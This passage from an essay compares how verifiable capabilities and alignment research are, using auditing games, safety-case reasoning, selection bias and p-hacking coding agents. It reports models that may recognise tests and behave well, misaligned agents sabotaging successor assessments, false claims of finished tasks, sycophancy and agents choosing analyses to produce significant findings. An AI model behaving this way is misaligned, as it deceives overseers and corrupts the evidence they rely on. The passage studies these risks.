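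These correlations come from older models that differ from one another in many ways at once, so they are weaker evidence about an experiment that changes one thing in one model. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation across language models between accuracy and the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. But they accept that the score may work well for comparing two ways of improving the same model's confidence estimates. A well-run comparison on one starting model can therefore be informative even when a ranking of different models on the same benchmark is not.

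Alignment researchers also have fewer held-out tests. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built agents to audit other models for concerning behaviours or goals (Marks 2025, *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*). They tested the agents with an *auditing game*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether an auditor can find it. They ran the agents many times with different tools and found that interpretability tools and a search through the training data seemed to help most. But they had only one high-quality model for open-ended audits and used it both to develop the agents and to evaluate them, which Marks calls "a massive no-no".

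This fault is especially tempting in auditing because most of the work lies in thinking of the right hypothesis, and testing it afterwards is fairly easy. A researcher who knows that the test model has a hidden habit of sabotage might, without meaning to, word the agent's instructions so that it looks for sabotage. The agent would then do well on the test but badly on a model with an unknown flaw.

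LIMR's overfitting was easy to expose because a mathematics competition supplies new problems every year. Getting a new auditing game takes much more work. Marks estimates that the first test model took 8 to 12 months of one person's work, and that he could now make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. That still costs much less than a full-size training run, so the results can be checked, but a team is less likely to have an unused test available.

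Marks thinks capabilities researchers have a real advantage because people who design model architectures agree that they want lower *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error closely related to loss. Someone could game this metric, but he says this doesn't seem to matter much in practice. This gives that part of the field a good answer to "which line went up", but it doesn't settle the comparison claim. The groups that studied Muon all measured loss and still disagreed about how much the optimizer helps.

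Comparing methods may sometimes be easier in alignment research than in capabilities research. In a reply to Marks, Fabien Roger argues that an auditing method will often either fail almost every time or succeed almost every time against a given test model, whereas capabilities progress often comes from stacking tricks worth a couple of points each. Large effects can be detected with few runs. Suppose an agent finds the flaw in all five runs with a new tool and in none of the five runs without it. If the tool made no difference, all five successes would land in the runs with the tool only once in 252 times. But Roger also expects the performance of auditing methods to vary massively between test models, while improvements on different capabilities benchmarks tend to go together. If he is right, alignment researchers will find comparison claims easier to check than many capabilities researchers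 do, but will have less reason to expect a result to transfer.

### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

All of these faults come from research that produces numbers, and some alignment research doesn't produce any. Carlsmith uses the term *empirical alignment research* for work that experiments can help people evaluate. One of his examples is the finding that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned more generally. Other researchers can repeat the training, propose a different explanation and test its predictions. People can evaluate *conceptual alignment research* only by thinking and arguing. It includes working out how an AI system might come to threaten people, or criticising a plan for aligning systems that don't exist yet.

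The label "conceptual" describes how people can evaluate the work, not how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also change category, and ideas about deceptive AI that began as theory have become testable as models have improved.

Carlsmith sees practical advantages in empirical alignment research. Researchers can inspect and alter a model far more freely than neuroscientists can a brain, and alignment experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. Where they do, an alignment team can run extra seeds and tuning that would take too much compute in a full-size optimizer study. He warns that this advantage may not last, because if ordinary training turned out to produce models that scheme against their developers,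 researchers might have to experiment with the most expensive stage of training.

Conceptual research has no experiments to replicate, so its errors are harder to see. It also depends on empirical research, because a safety case has to combine many experimental results into one judgement about risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry that even correct research could be combined into an overconfident assessment. For example, if five safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises all five as tests and behaves well throughout, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, or 5,000 times higher. Even if every test were perfectly reproducible, rerunning them would not reveal that the assumption of independence was wrong.

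Carlsmith suggests that experiments could still improve this kind of judgement. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people catch them. This would show which review methods detect planted mistakes, but someone would still have to decide whether the errors in a real safety case are similar.

The two fields begin to differ when researchers need to know whether a result transfers to new cases. A capabilities team can find out whether a method works at a larger scale by paying for the run. An alignment team can also pay to test its method on a larger model, but it mainly wants to know about models that could do serious harm if the method failed. In another reply to Marks, Ryan Greenblatt says his largest concern is that auditing games will turn out to be unlike the cases he fears most. Today's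 systems are bad at concealing secret aims, so simply probing their behaviour works very well, but he doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him.

Marks proposes a partial test: auditors could examine released models whose faults came to light in use, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, and see whether their methods would have found the problem. This would test the methods on flaws that researchers hadn't planted. But it can only cover faults that people eventually noticed, so it would miss any model that successfully hides its aims.

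Unreliable capabilities results therefore narrow the gap between the two fields considerably for the claims researchers deal with every day, but much less for claims about dangerous systems.

| Kind of claim | Capabilities research | Alignment research | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Rerunning the test is cheap. Faulty tests, leaked answers and cheating can make the score misleading. | Rerunning the test is cheap. Noisy judges and overlap with general capability can make the score misleading. | Small |
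| Comparison | Researchers need several seeds and equal tuning. Many gains are small, and some experiments are very expensive. | Researchers need the same controls. Experiments are often cheaper, but good held-out tests can be scarce. | Small, and sometimes in alignment's favour |
| Transfer | Researchers can repeat the comparison on other models or at full size if someone pays for it. | Researchers can repeat it on other models, but may be unable to do so safely on the most dangerous ones. | Grows with the danger of the system |
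| End-goal | Developers can release a system and see whether people find it useful. They can usually recover from a failure. | People must judge safety from indirect evidence, because the direct test could cause the harm. | Large |

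## How wrong results get corrected later, and at what cost

AI systems have become more useful even though many papers on how to improve them are unreliable. One defence of the verifiability gap starts from this fact. If a claimed capabilities improvement is false, someone will probably find out later, because the method fails in a larger training run or customers dislike the product, and the developer loses time and money. But people may find out that a safety assurance was false only when the system does harm. On this view, capabilities researchers can get by with poor early checks as long as later checks are good and they can recover from their mistakes.

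### What a second test adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 ideas for improving its next model, and that 50 of them would help. Researchers test each idea once on a small model. The test is noisy, so it passes 80% of the good ideas but also 20% of the bad ones. That makes 40 good ideas and 190 bad ones, so only 17% of the ideas that pass would help. If the researchers published a paper about each apparent success, about five in six papers would be wrong.

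The company then retests the 230 ideas on a larger model, with several seeds and a well-tuned baseline. This test also passes 80% of the good ideas, but only 5% of the bad ones. It leaves 32 good ideas and nine or ten bad ones, so about 77% of the remaining ideas are good.

The same calculation in odds shows where the improvement comes from. At the start, the odds that an idea is good are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A good idea is four times as likely as a bad one to pass the small test, so a pass raises the odds to 4 to 19. A good idea is 16 times as likely as a bad one to pass the large test, so a second pass raises the odds to 64 to 19, a probability of 77%. Passing another independent test as good as the large one would raise the probability to 98%.

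A process in which most early results are false can therefore still produce reliable ones, but it is expensive. The company pays for 230 larger experiments to find 32 real improvements, or about seven experiments per improvement.

It also loses 18 of its 50 good ideas, ten in the small test and eight in the large one. These errors are much less likely to be found, because nobody has a reason to return to an idea that failed. The long disagreement over the optimizer Muon shows how easily a good idea could be lost, since poor settings on a larger model can hide a real gain.

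### Tests with the same flaw

The rise from 17% to 77% depends on the two tests being independent, meaning that a bad idea that passed the small test is no more likely than any other bad idea to pass the large one. This is reasonable if the idea passed because of lucky random seeds, since the large test uses new seeds, but wrong if it passed because the baseline was badly tuned and the researchers carried the same settings over to the larger model.

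Suppose some of the 190 bad ideas succeeded because of a flaw that both tests share, and these ideas pass the large test 80% of the time, as often as good ones do. The table shows what the company is left with.

| Share of the 190 bad ideas that benefit from the shared flaw | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share of remaining ideas that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | about 10 | 77% |
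| One in ten | 32 | about 24 | 57% |
| Half | 32 | about 81 | 28% |
| All | 32 | 152 | 17% |

In the last row, the company has paid for 230 large experiments and discarded eight good ideas. Its results are no more reliable than if it had skipped the large test. Even a flaw that affects one bad idea in ten removes a substantial part of the benefit.

Evidence that an AI system is safe can have the same weakness, as with the five safety tests that one model might recognise. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI agent has written ten papers, each providing evidence that its successor is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rest on the same theory of how such agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong. Papers can also share a fault because they use the same methods, the agents that wrote them had the same training, or the human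 reviewers have the same biases.

Some of these connections are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others can appear suddenly. For example, if the successor learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

Capabilities researchers can have shared flaws too. For example, a badly tuned baseline can mislead a whole laboratory. But the baseline doesn't affect whether customers find the finished system useful, so customers' experience provides a further check.

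### Many changes in one run

The calculation assumed that the company could test each promising idea separately on a larger model. This is rarely practical at full size, because one training run can cost as much as all the smaller experiments combined. A team will instead test the changes together.

Suppose each good change saves 2% of the training compute, each bad one wastes 0.5%, and the effects add up. If the team picks ten changes that passed only the small test, on average fewer than two of them will be good. The savings come to about 3.5% and the waste to about 4.1%, so the new recipe is slightly worse than the old one. Ten changes that have also passed an independent large test will include nearly eight good ones and save a net 14% or so.

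The team can't tell from that run which two or three of the ten changes were useless. Finding out would take ten more full-size training runs, each leaving out one change, to remove a waste of about 1%. Keeping all ten changes would make more sense. The next team then inherits the useless ones as part of a recipe known to work, and may spend time adjusting them.

Large runs are therefore better at correcting recipes than at correcting claims about what each ingredient does. This makes them less useful for training an AI research agent, because rewarding all ten ideas in a successful run equally would also give the agent credit for the bad ones.

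### What overall progress shows

AI systems keep improving, which would be hard to explain if capabilities researchers never corrected their mistakes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

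A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data from 1 September 2026, estimates that the best *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, a gain equal to the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 takes about 17 months.

So developers are clearly doing something right. But this is weak evidence that individual results are reliable, because progress doesn't require most of them to be true. With the savings and losses assumed above, a bundle of changes makes training cheaper whenever more than one in five is good. A field could improve steadily even if four-fifths of its claimed improvements were useless, as long as those did little damage.

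The improvement also has causes other than better methods. Training a larger model on more data with last year's recipe usually produces a better model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more compute for answering each question, and had them write out their reasoning. The index can't separate these effects, let alone show how much any single paper contributed.

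Epoch AI's trend also leaves out failures, because Epoch fits it only to models that set a record when they came out. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, when the best model was at 144.6. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 152.6 and the best model 158.6, so Meta's gap to the best model had shrunk from 11.6 points to 6. These scores show that a company can release a weak model and recover, but they don't show what went wrong with Llama 4 or whether Meta found out.

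Finally, the index consists of benchmark scores, and combining many benchmarks cancels only the errors they don't share. If developers train for most of the benchmarks, or if questions from many of them leak, the average will also be too high. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, all of which lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

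The exception was an index made from WeirdML V2, where progress continued at the same rate. This test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on this kind of task, but also warns that a change of pace is hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is more generally cautious about using benchmarks to measure how much models improve. Even if a higher score always means a better model, a 15-point gain at one end of the scale may not represent the same improvement as a 15-point gain at the other. The overall trend makes it very unlikely that capabilities research is making little net progress, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers get fast and reliable feedback on particular ideas.

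### Feedback that is safe to collect

The argument for the gap also depends on how much harm a mistake does. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback, using a new drug as an example. Testing the drug in a petri dish puts nobody at risk, but it may not predict what the drug does in a person. Giving it to patients shows its effect directly, but a patient may have died by the time anyone learns that the drug fails.

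A company that wants a profitable AI system can approach the direct test gradually. It might score the system on practice tasks, then let its own staff use it, then offer it to a few customers and see what they pay. The financial and legal risks grow along the way, but Griffin thinks they may grow smoothly, and that even the riskiest option could give an irresponsible company some feedback.

Profit can in principle help evaluate fuzzy work too. A document about company culture is hard to grade, but a company can try to measure whether it makes more money as a result. In practice, one document will have a tiny effect among hundreds of others. Griffin accepts that such rewards may be sparse, and thinks this difficulty affects alignment and capabilities research more equally.

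In reply to Carlsmith, a LessWrong reader proposed revenue as an objective measure and suggested that the world's output of chips and electricity could later serve the same purpose. Revenue shows whether people will pay for a system, but not which method made it better. It can also reward faults. If users enjoy flattery, a sycophantic model may earn more than an honest one, at least until they notice.

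Alignment researchers cannot work up gradually to testing the most dangerous systems directly. Human review is a safer substitute, but if developers reward agents for alignment research that looks good to reviewers, they may get research that only looks good. Griffin therefore thinks a lot depends on whether anyone can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. Without such tasks, automated alignment research could fail even if alignment is solvable.

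Griffin claims that the feedback in automated capabilities research isn't itself dangerous, though he doesn't claim that automating the research is safe, since it may produce a misaligned system. His claim about feedback is true of today's products, but it becomes less clear as systems grow more powerful. A company can find out what a dangerous system would earn only by putting it to work, which is also the test of whether it is safe. At that point, the most direct check on capabilities carries the same risk as the most direct check on alignment. But a careless company might still run the capabilities check, and would see the revenue before the harm.

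### Why alignment researchers can't rely on a second try

Scientists have usually recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through this substance, although they had no evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The correction took decades, but the mistaken belief did no great harm in the meantime.

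This process works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, and Bowkis and colleagues cite psychology as an example. It also doesn't guarantee steady improvement, because the share of correct work in a field can fall. They argue that alignment researchers are in an even worse position, because if an assessment of a system is too optimistic, the developer may release the system before anyone finds the error.

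The danger grows if AI agents do the research. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps gather evidence that the next is safe. Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of clearing a misaligned agent at each step. Over ten independent steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

A capabilities team with the same error rate would lose a few training runs and carry on. In the alignment plan, the misaligned agent then helps assess its successor. It may sabotage the work or leave out what matters, so one mistake makes later mistakes more likely and harder to find. The 18% is only the chance that something goes wrong at least once, and doesn't account for whether anyone could correct it afterwards.

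Anthropic thinks models able to automate much of AI research and development could plausibly be only a couple of years away. It wants researchers to deal soon with models that interfere with their own safety measures or hide dangerous abilities, because such models would carry out the first high-stakes independent alignment projects.

Better measurements may not be enough to catch the most serious errors. Marks wants to make the auditing of AI systems a science with scores that go up. Richard Ngo objects that great science comes from new models of the world that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. A nineteenth-century physicist could have measured the properties of light ever more precisely while still believing in the aether. Ngo's objection also applies to capabilities research, but a capabilities researcher with the wrong theory can still build a useful product by trial and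 error. The theory matters more in a safety assessment because it is the reason to expect a system to behave well in untested situations.

### Alignment failures that people do catch

Many alignment failures are nevertheless ordinary, visible and fixable. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after people had used it. Developers also find some faults by testing. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' written reasoning reveals their intentions or their behavior is obviously deceptive.

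These failures give alignment researchers the kind of feedback that capabilities researchers have. A developer can change the training, release the new model and see whether complaints stop. The two-stage calculation applies here too. If a paper falsely claims that a method reduces sycophancy, the method will probably fail on a larger model or in use, and the harm will usually be limited. Some users may still be badly hurt, so "recoverable" means only that the developer can correct the system.

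How far this goes depends on how closely future systems resemble present ones. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that they will be largely scaled-up versions of current models. If so, researchers have some reason to trust that safety methods developed on today's models will work later. The post also concludes that a method that shows no sign of working now is unlikely to work on future systems.

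Some researchers have become much more confident about alignment. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, many people in the field thought for most of the 2010s that they might have to solve alignment on the first try. The article reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso has since left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. These are informed judgements, but the systems that would test them do not exist yet. Transformer considers some of the biggest problems far from solved.

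The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe relies on each generation of agents being only a little more capable than the last, so that the older agents can still do the research needed to align the newer ones. The Epoch AI data are somewhat encouraging, because between September 2024 and June 2026 each new record-holder among reasoning models beat the previous one by about two points on average, and only one improved by more than four.

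A model whose benchmark average rises only slightly could still have gained an important new ability, such as reliably recognising tests or hiding a plan from reviewers. A model with such an ability would stop producing the visible failures that researchers now learn from. Fewer reported problems could then mean either that the methods work or that the model has become better at concealing its faults, and a developer could not tell which by counting reports.

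Capabilities research can also produce errors that people can't recover from. METR's capability estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. If a developer gave a future model few safeguards because of a mistakenly low estimate, the error could lead to serious harm. Whether people can recover from an error depends more on how they use the result than on which field produced it.

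Carlsmith proposes using the recoverable cases to help with the others. He is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof. If that succeeds, AI agents could do a huge amount of it, and the results could help people automate the conceptual work safely. The plan makes good use of the research where mistakes come to light, but its final step still requires people to judge that methods tested on visible failures will also work on hidden ones.

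## Why agents that try many methods overstate their gains

The failed results described above came from human researchers. An AI research agent can write and test hundreds of versions of a training method in the time a person takes to try a few. Trying more versions should turn up more good ideas. But if the agent reports the best score it found, that score overstates how good the winning version is, and the overstatement grows with the number of attempts. Statisticians call this *selection bias*, or the *winner's curse*.

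In the earlier example of a company testing 1,000 ideas, some worthless ideas passed because of noise. Selection bias also inflates the apparent gain from ideas that do work.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an agent invents new training methods that are all exactly as good as the baseline. Scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and we know the baseline's true average. If the agent tries one method once, the apparent gain is zero on average, since good and bad luck are equally likely.

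Now suppose the agent tries two methods and keeps the higher score. The two scores differ by about 1.13 points on average. The higher one lies half that distance above their midpoint, which still averages zero, so the method it keeps appears to beat the baseline by about 0.56 points on average. This bias comes entirely from keeping the higher score, since both measurements were fair.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, give the general formula. If *J* methods have the same true average μ, and their scores vary independently around it in a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, then

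expected best score = μ + *s* × *c*<sub>J</sub>

where *c*<sub>J</sub> is the average highest value among *J* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 150 draws it is about 2.6, so the best of 150 worthless methods will appear about 2.6 points better than the baseline. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them will beat it by two points or more.

Running each method with five seeds and averaging the scores divides the noise by √5, from 1 point to about 0.45. The best of the 150 then appears only about 1.2 points better.

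| Worthless methods tried | Apparent gain of the best, one seed each | Apparent gain of the best, five seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Making trials easier to run therefore worsens the bias, because agents run more of them. A student with time for two experiments can overstate his best result by about half a point, while an agent that runs 1,000 can overstate its best by more than three. The bias grows slowly with the number of trials, though, and using more seeds reduces it substantially. The best of 10,000 methods with five seeds each is overstated slightly less than the best of 16 methods with one seed each.

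An agent that tries many methods can still report its gains fairly accurately, but its reward may encourage it to overstate them. With a budget of 150 training runs, it could try 150 methods once each or 30 methods five times each. If none of the methods works, the first plan produces an apparent gain of 2.6 points and the second about 0.9. An agent rewarded for its best reported score therefore does better with the first plan.

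The bias also grows in proportion to the noise, which is often much larger than 1 point. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran a small language model repeatedly on the AIME'24 mathematics problems, its scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. An agent that made 16 useless changes to such a model and tested each once should expect the best to look about 8.5 points better. The published gains for several methods are about that size.

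### What a search really finds

Searching can still be useful, because some methods do work. Suppose the true effects of the 150 methods also follow a bell curve, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The scores now vary because of both true effects and noise, with a combined standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12. The method with the highest score will appear about 3 points better than the baseline.

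True differences between methods account for 0.25 of the total variance of 1.25, so on average 20% of the winner's roughly 3-point apparent gain is real. The method has improved the model by about 0.6 points, and the other 2.4 are luck. With five seeds per method, the winner would appear only 1.8 points better, but about 1 point of that would be real, because the extra seeds make it easier to select a better method.

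With one seed per method, trying 1,000 methods instead of 150 would raise the real gain from 0.6 to about 0.7 points, and the apparent gain from 3 to 3.6. The larger search finds a better method, but most of the increase in the apparent gain is luck.

The formula can overstate the bias in practice. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured it on 58 classification datasets, using records of automated model searches. For each search, it compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that scored best on a separate validation set. The average difference was 0.11 percentage points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80, with small dips in between.

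The bias grew with the size of the search, but it was about five times smaller than a theoretical bound based on the expected maximum. Part of the gap arises because the bound is relative to an average candidate, while the measured bias is relative to one that was already well chosen. Candidates in a real search also tend to resemble one another, so 80 of them may provide far fewer than 80 independent chances of a lucky result.

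### Choosing on a small test

The bias can be much larger when the test is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model receives its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The program scores the new versions on a fixed set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also measured the true effect on 600 questions not used in the selection.

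In a preregistered study, the final score on a selection set of 16 questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Each question in a set of 16 is worth 6.25 points, so two or three lucky answers would be enough to produce a gap of about the size seen with the smaller set.

Most rewrites were harmful, so the loops had many chances to accept a harmful one as an improvement. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did, depending on the setting. Suppose a rewrite lowers the true score by 1 point and the noise in measuring its effect has a standard deviation of 1 point. The rewrite will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the apparent gain will average about half a point.

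If the loop keeps accepting changes like this, the system could deteriorate while its log shows one improvement after another. Hu and Tang derive this result for loops that draw new test questions every round. They saw signs of deterioration in their exploratory runs, but not in the registered study.

One possible reason is that the loops reused the same questions. An instruction that won through luck has an inflated score, and the next candidate has to beat that score. This may block some bad changes, but it can also block good ones. With a larger selection set, held-out gains grew on a question-sorting task but not on school mathematics problems. The evidence that these loops overstate their gains is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they choose instructions badly.

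### A good program or a good idea

An agent's results depend on the program it writes to test an idea, as well as on luck in the seed or the test questions. Another program for the same idea may work better or worse. If the agent writes an unusually good program for a mediocre idea, it may credit the idea with a gain that came from the code. Ning and colleagues call this variation between programs the *implementation lottery*.

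To measure it, the researchers finalized short descriptions of ideas before any agent wrote code. Each description specified what the program had to do and which choices were left open. The ideas included ways to filter the input data and rules for stopping training early. The tasks were *tabular classification*, in which a program learns to sort items into categories from a table of measurements. The baseline was a standard method for such tables. Agents built on DeepSeek models then wrote separate programs for each idea in fresh sessions. The researchers collected 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks.

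The main comparison used 18 of the tasks, with four ideas for each. One kind of agent could make only four calls to the model and two repairs, while a freer kind could read and edit files over a longer session. The researchers scored five programs for each idea on one part of the data, picked the idea with the highest average score, and kept its best program. They then tested this program on another part of the data, alongside twelve newly written programs for the same idea. They fixed all their choices before looking at the new results.

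| Average gain over the baseline, in percentage points | Restricted agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to select it | about 0.7 | about 1.5 |
| Selected program, on the final data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea, on the final data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The first drop, from 0.7 to 0.48 and from 1.5 to 0.80, is roughly what selection bias would produce, although the researchers also trained the programs on slightly more data for the final test. The second drop seems to have occurred because the selected program was better than most. It kept an advantage of 0.38 or 0.45 points over new programs on data that wasn't used to select it. Programs that did well on the first part of the data also tended to do well on the second, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68 among programs for the same idea.

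Someone who uses the selected code on similar data can therefore expect gains of about 0.48 and 0.80, while someone who writes a new program from a description of the idea should expect 0.10 or 0.35. Most machine learning papers report an idea but test only one program, and their readers usually write their own, which weakens the papers' claims about how methods compare. A held-out test would not have exposed this problem, because the selected program does perform better on new data.

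Part of the advantage is reliability. Ning and colleagues scored a program that failed to run as 10% below the baseline, and they penalised programs that strayed from the description. An agent that writes new code risks these penalties again, while the selected program has already run at least once.

### How much weight the lottery results can bear

Ning and colleagues mainly tested whether agents choose better ideas when they write several programs for each idea, and the selected-code comparison was secondary. They compared choosing by one program with choosing by the average of five, and choosing by the best of three with choosing by the average of three. They ran both comparisons for both kinds of agent and found no clear difference in any of the four tests. After correction for the number of tests, the smallest p-value was 0.56. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least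 as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, so 0.56 is no evidence of a real difference.

This null result is a little surprising, because choosing by the best program ought to favour ideas whose programs vary more in score. If two ideas have the same average score, but their programs' scores have standard deviations of 1 and 3 points, the best of five programs will average about 1.2 points above the mean for the first idea and 3.5 for the second, so the second will usually be chosen. The tests may have been too small to show an effect, since most tasks produced little or no difference, and they don't show that one program is enough.

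The advantage of selected code also depends heavily on a few tasks. The averages are 0.38 and 0.45 points, but the medians are only 0.03 and 0.02. Leaving out the most influential task reduces the averages to 0.20 and 0.14. Among programs that a language model had judged faithful to the idea, the freer agent's advantage was 0.33 points, and removing one task cut it to 0.01. Which program the agent kept hardly mattered on most tasks but mattered a lot on a few, and an agent working on a single problem can't easily tell which kind it has.

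These experiments used small datasets, models from one developer and a few familiar techniques. Training a language model involves many more choices, which may lead agents to overstate their gains even more, but we can't estimate how much more from these tables.

### More seeds or more programs

An agent that wants to know how good an idea is can run the same program with more seeds or write another program. Ning and colleagues use a classical formula to choose between them. Suppose the agent writes *J* programs and runs each with *K* seeds. Let σ<sub>M</sub> be the standard deviation between programs and σ<sub>R</sub> the standard deviation between seeds of one program. The variance of the idea's estimated average is then

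σ<sub>M</sub>² / *J* + σ<sub>R</sub>² / (*J* × *K*)

More seeds shrink only the second term. If an idea has been implemented in only one program, a thousand seeds will give a precise score for that program but no information about how another implementation would score.

Now suppose that a program costs *c*<sub>M</sub> to write and *c*<sub>R</sub> to run with one seed, so the total cost is *J* × (*c*<sub>M</sub> + *K* × *c*<sub>R</sub>). For a fixed budget, the number of seeds per program that minimises the variance is

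*K*\* = (σ<sub>R</sub> / σ<sub>M</sub>) × √(*c*<sub>M</sub> / *c*<sub>R</sub>)

Extra seeds are worthwhile when accuracy varies a lot between seeds compared with between programs, or when writing a program takes much longer than running it. Neither was true here. Between 69% and 83% of the programs got exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds. Writing and reviewing a program took about 35 seconds for the restricted agent and 46 for the freer one, while running a seed took 14 and 12 seconds. A new program therefore took 2.6 times as long as a new seed for the restricted agent and 3.7 times as long for the freer one. A second seed would have been worthwhile only if these ratios had been above about 13 and 9.5, so the best plan was to run every program once and spend the rest of the budget on new programs.

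The same formula gives a very different answer for human researchers. If a person needs two working days to write a program that runs in 14 seconds, writing takes about 4,000 times as long as running, and the ideal number of seeds is around 25. Repeating seeds makes sense when code takes much longer to write than to run. Agents write code much faster, so an agent that copies this habit may be checking the wrong thing.

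The advice to use one seed won't carry over to every kind of research. In this study, results for early-stopping rules varied more between seeds than between programs. Reinforcement learning is notorious for variation between seeds, so a single run of each program could be badly misleading there. The cost ratio also leaves out the work of checking that each new program still implements the same idea.

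### Significant findings in data with no effects

The agents in these studies searched for high scores because they were told to. It is less obvious what an agent will do when asked for a sound conclusion and left to choose the method. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested this in economics-style data analysis, where the aim is to find out whether something has an effect. Researchers in this field usually call a result *significant* if its p-value is 0.05 or less. When there is no effect, a properly planned test will still give a significant result 5% of the time.

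A simulated trial of an employment support programme had 2,000 participants, half of whom received the support. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, at 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of them. The agent could choose the outcome, the group of participants and the details of the analysis. It was told that the team needed a "compelling, defensible finding" for its next study, but was also asked to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

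| Model | Share of datasets with a significant headline finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

Every one of these findings is false. If the 18 outcome measurements were independent and an agent ran one simple test on each, it would find at least one significant result in about 60% of datasets. To reach 98%, it would need about 76 independent tests. The agents had many more tests to choose from because they could also look at subgroups and adjust for different characteristics. The two Claude models and GPT-6.1-Sol typically reported running between 300 and 400 tests.

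The individual analyses were sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's code on new datasets that also contained no effects, it gave significant results about 5% of the time, as it should. The error was in choosing the analysis after seeing the results, so a reviewer who read only the final code would have missed it.

Simulated data might have encouraged odd behaviour, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with data from three published studies. In two, they shuffled the records of who had received the treatment, and in the third they added an imaginary treatment. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 such datasets.

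### Correcting a finding by replaying the agent

A statistician who knew how the agent chose its analysis could correct the p-value. This is nearly impossible with a human researcher, because nobody can wipe the person's memory and see what they would report from different data. But an agent can start again from the same instructions with different data, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly its choice of analysis depends on a favourable result.

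First the agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value, *u*. The researchers then draw many random subsamples, each containing, for example, a tenth of the participants. They run the agent's finished code on every subsample, which takes almost no time, and sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is at or below *u* and those where it is higher. They then give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent and count how often the copies pick the same analysis as the original.

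If the agent picks it equally often in both groups, its choice doesn't depend on the result and the p-value can stand. If it picks the analysis with probability *a* in the favourable group and *b* in the other, the corrected p-value is

*u* × *a* / (*u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *b*)

The denominator is the overall probability of choosing the analysis when there is no effect, because a valid p-value then falls at or below *u* with probability *u*.

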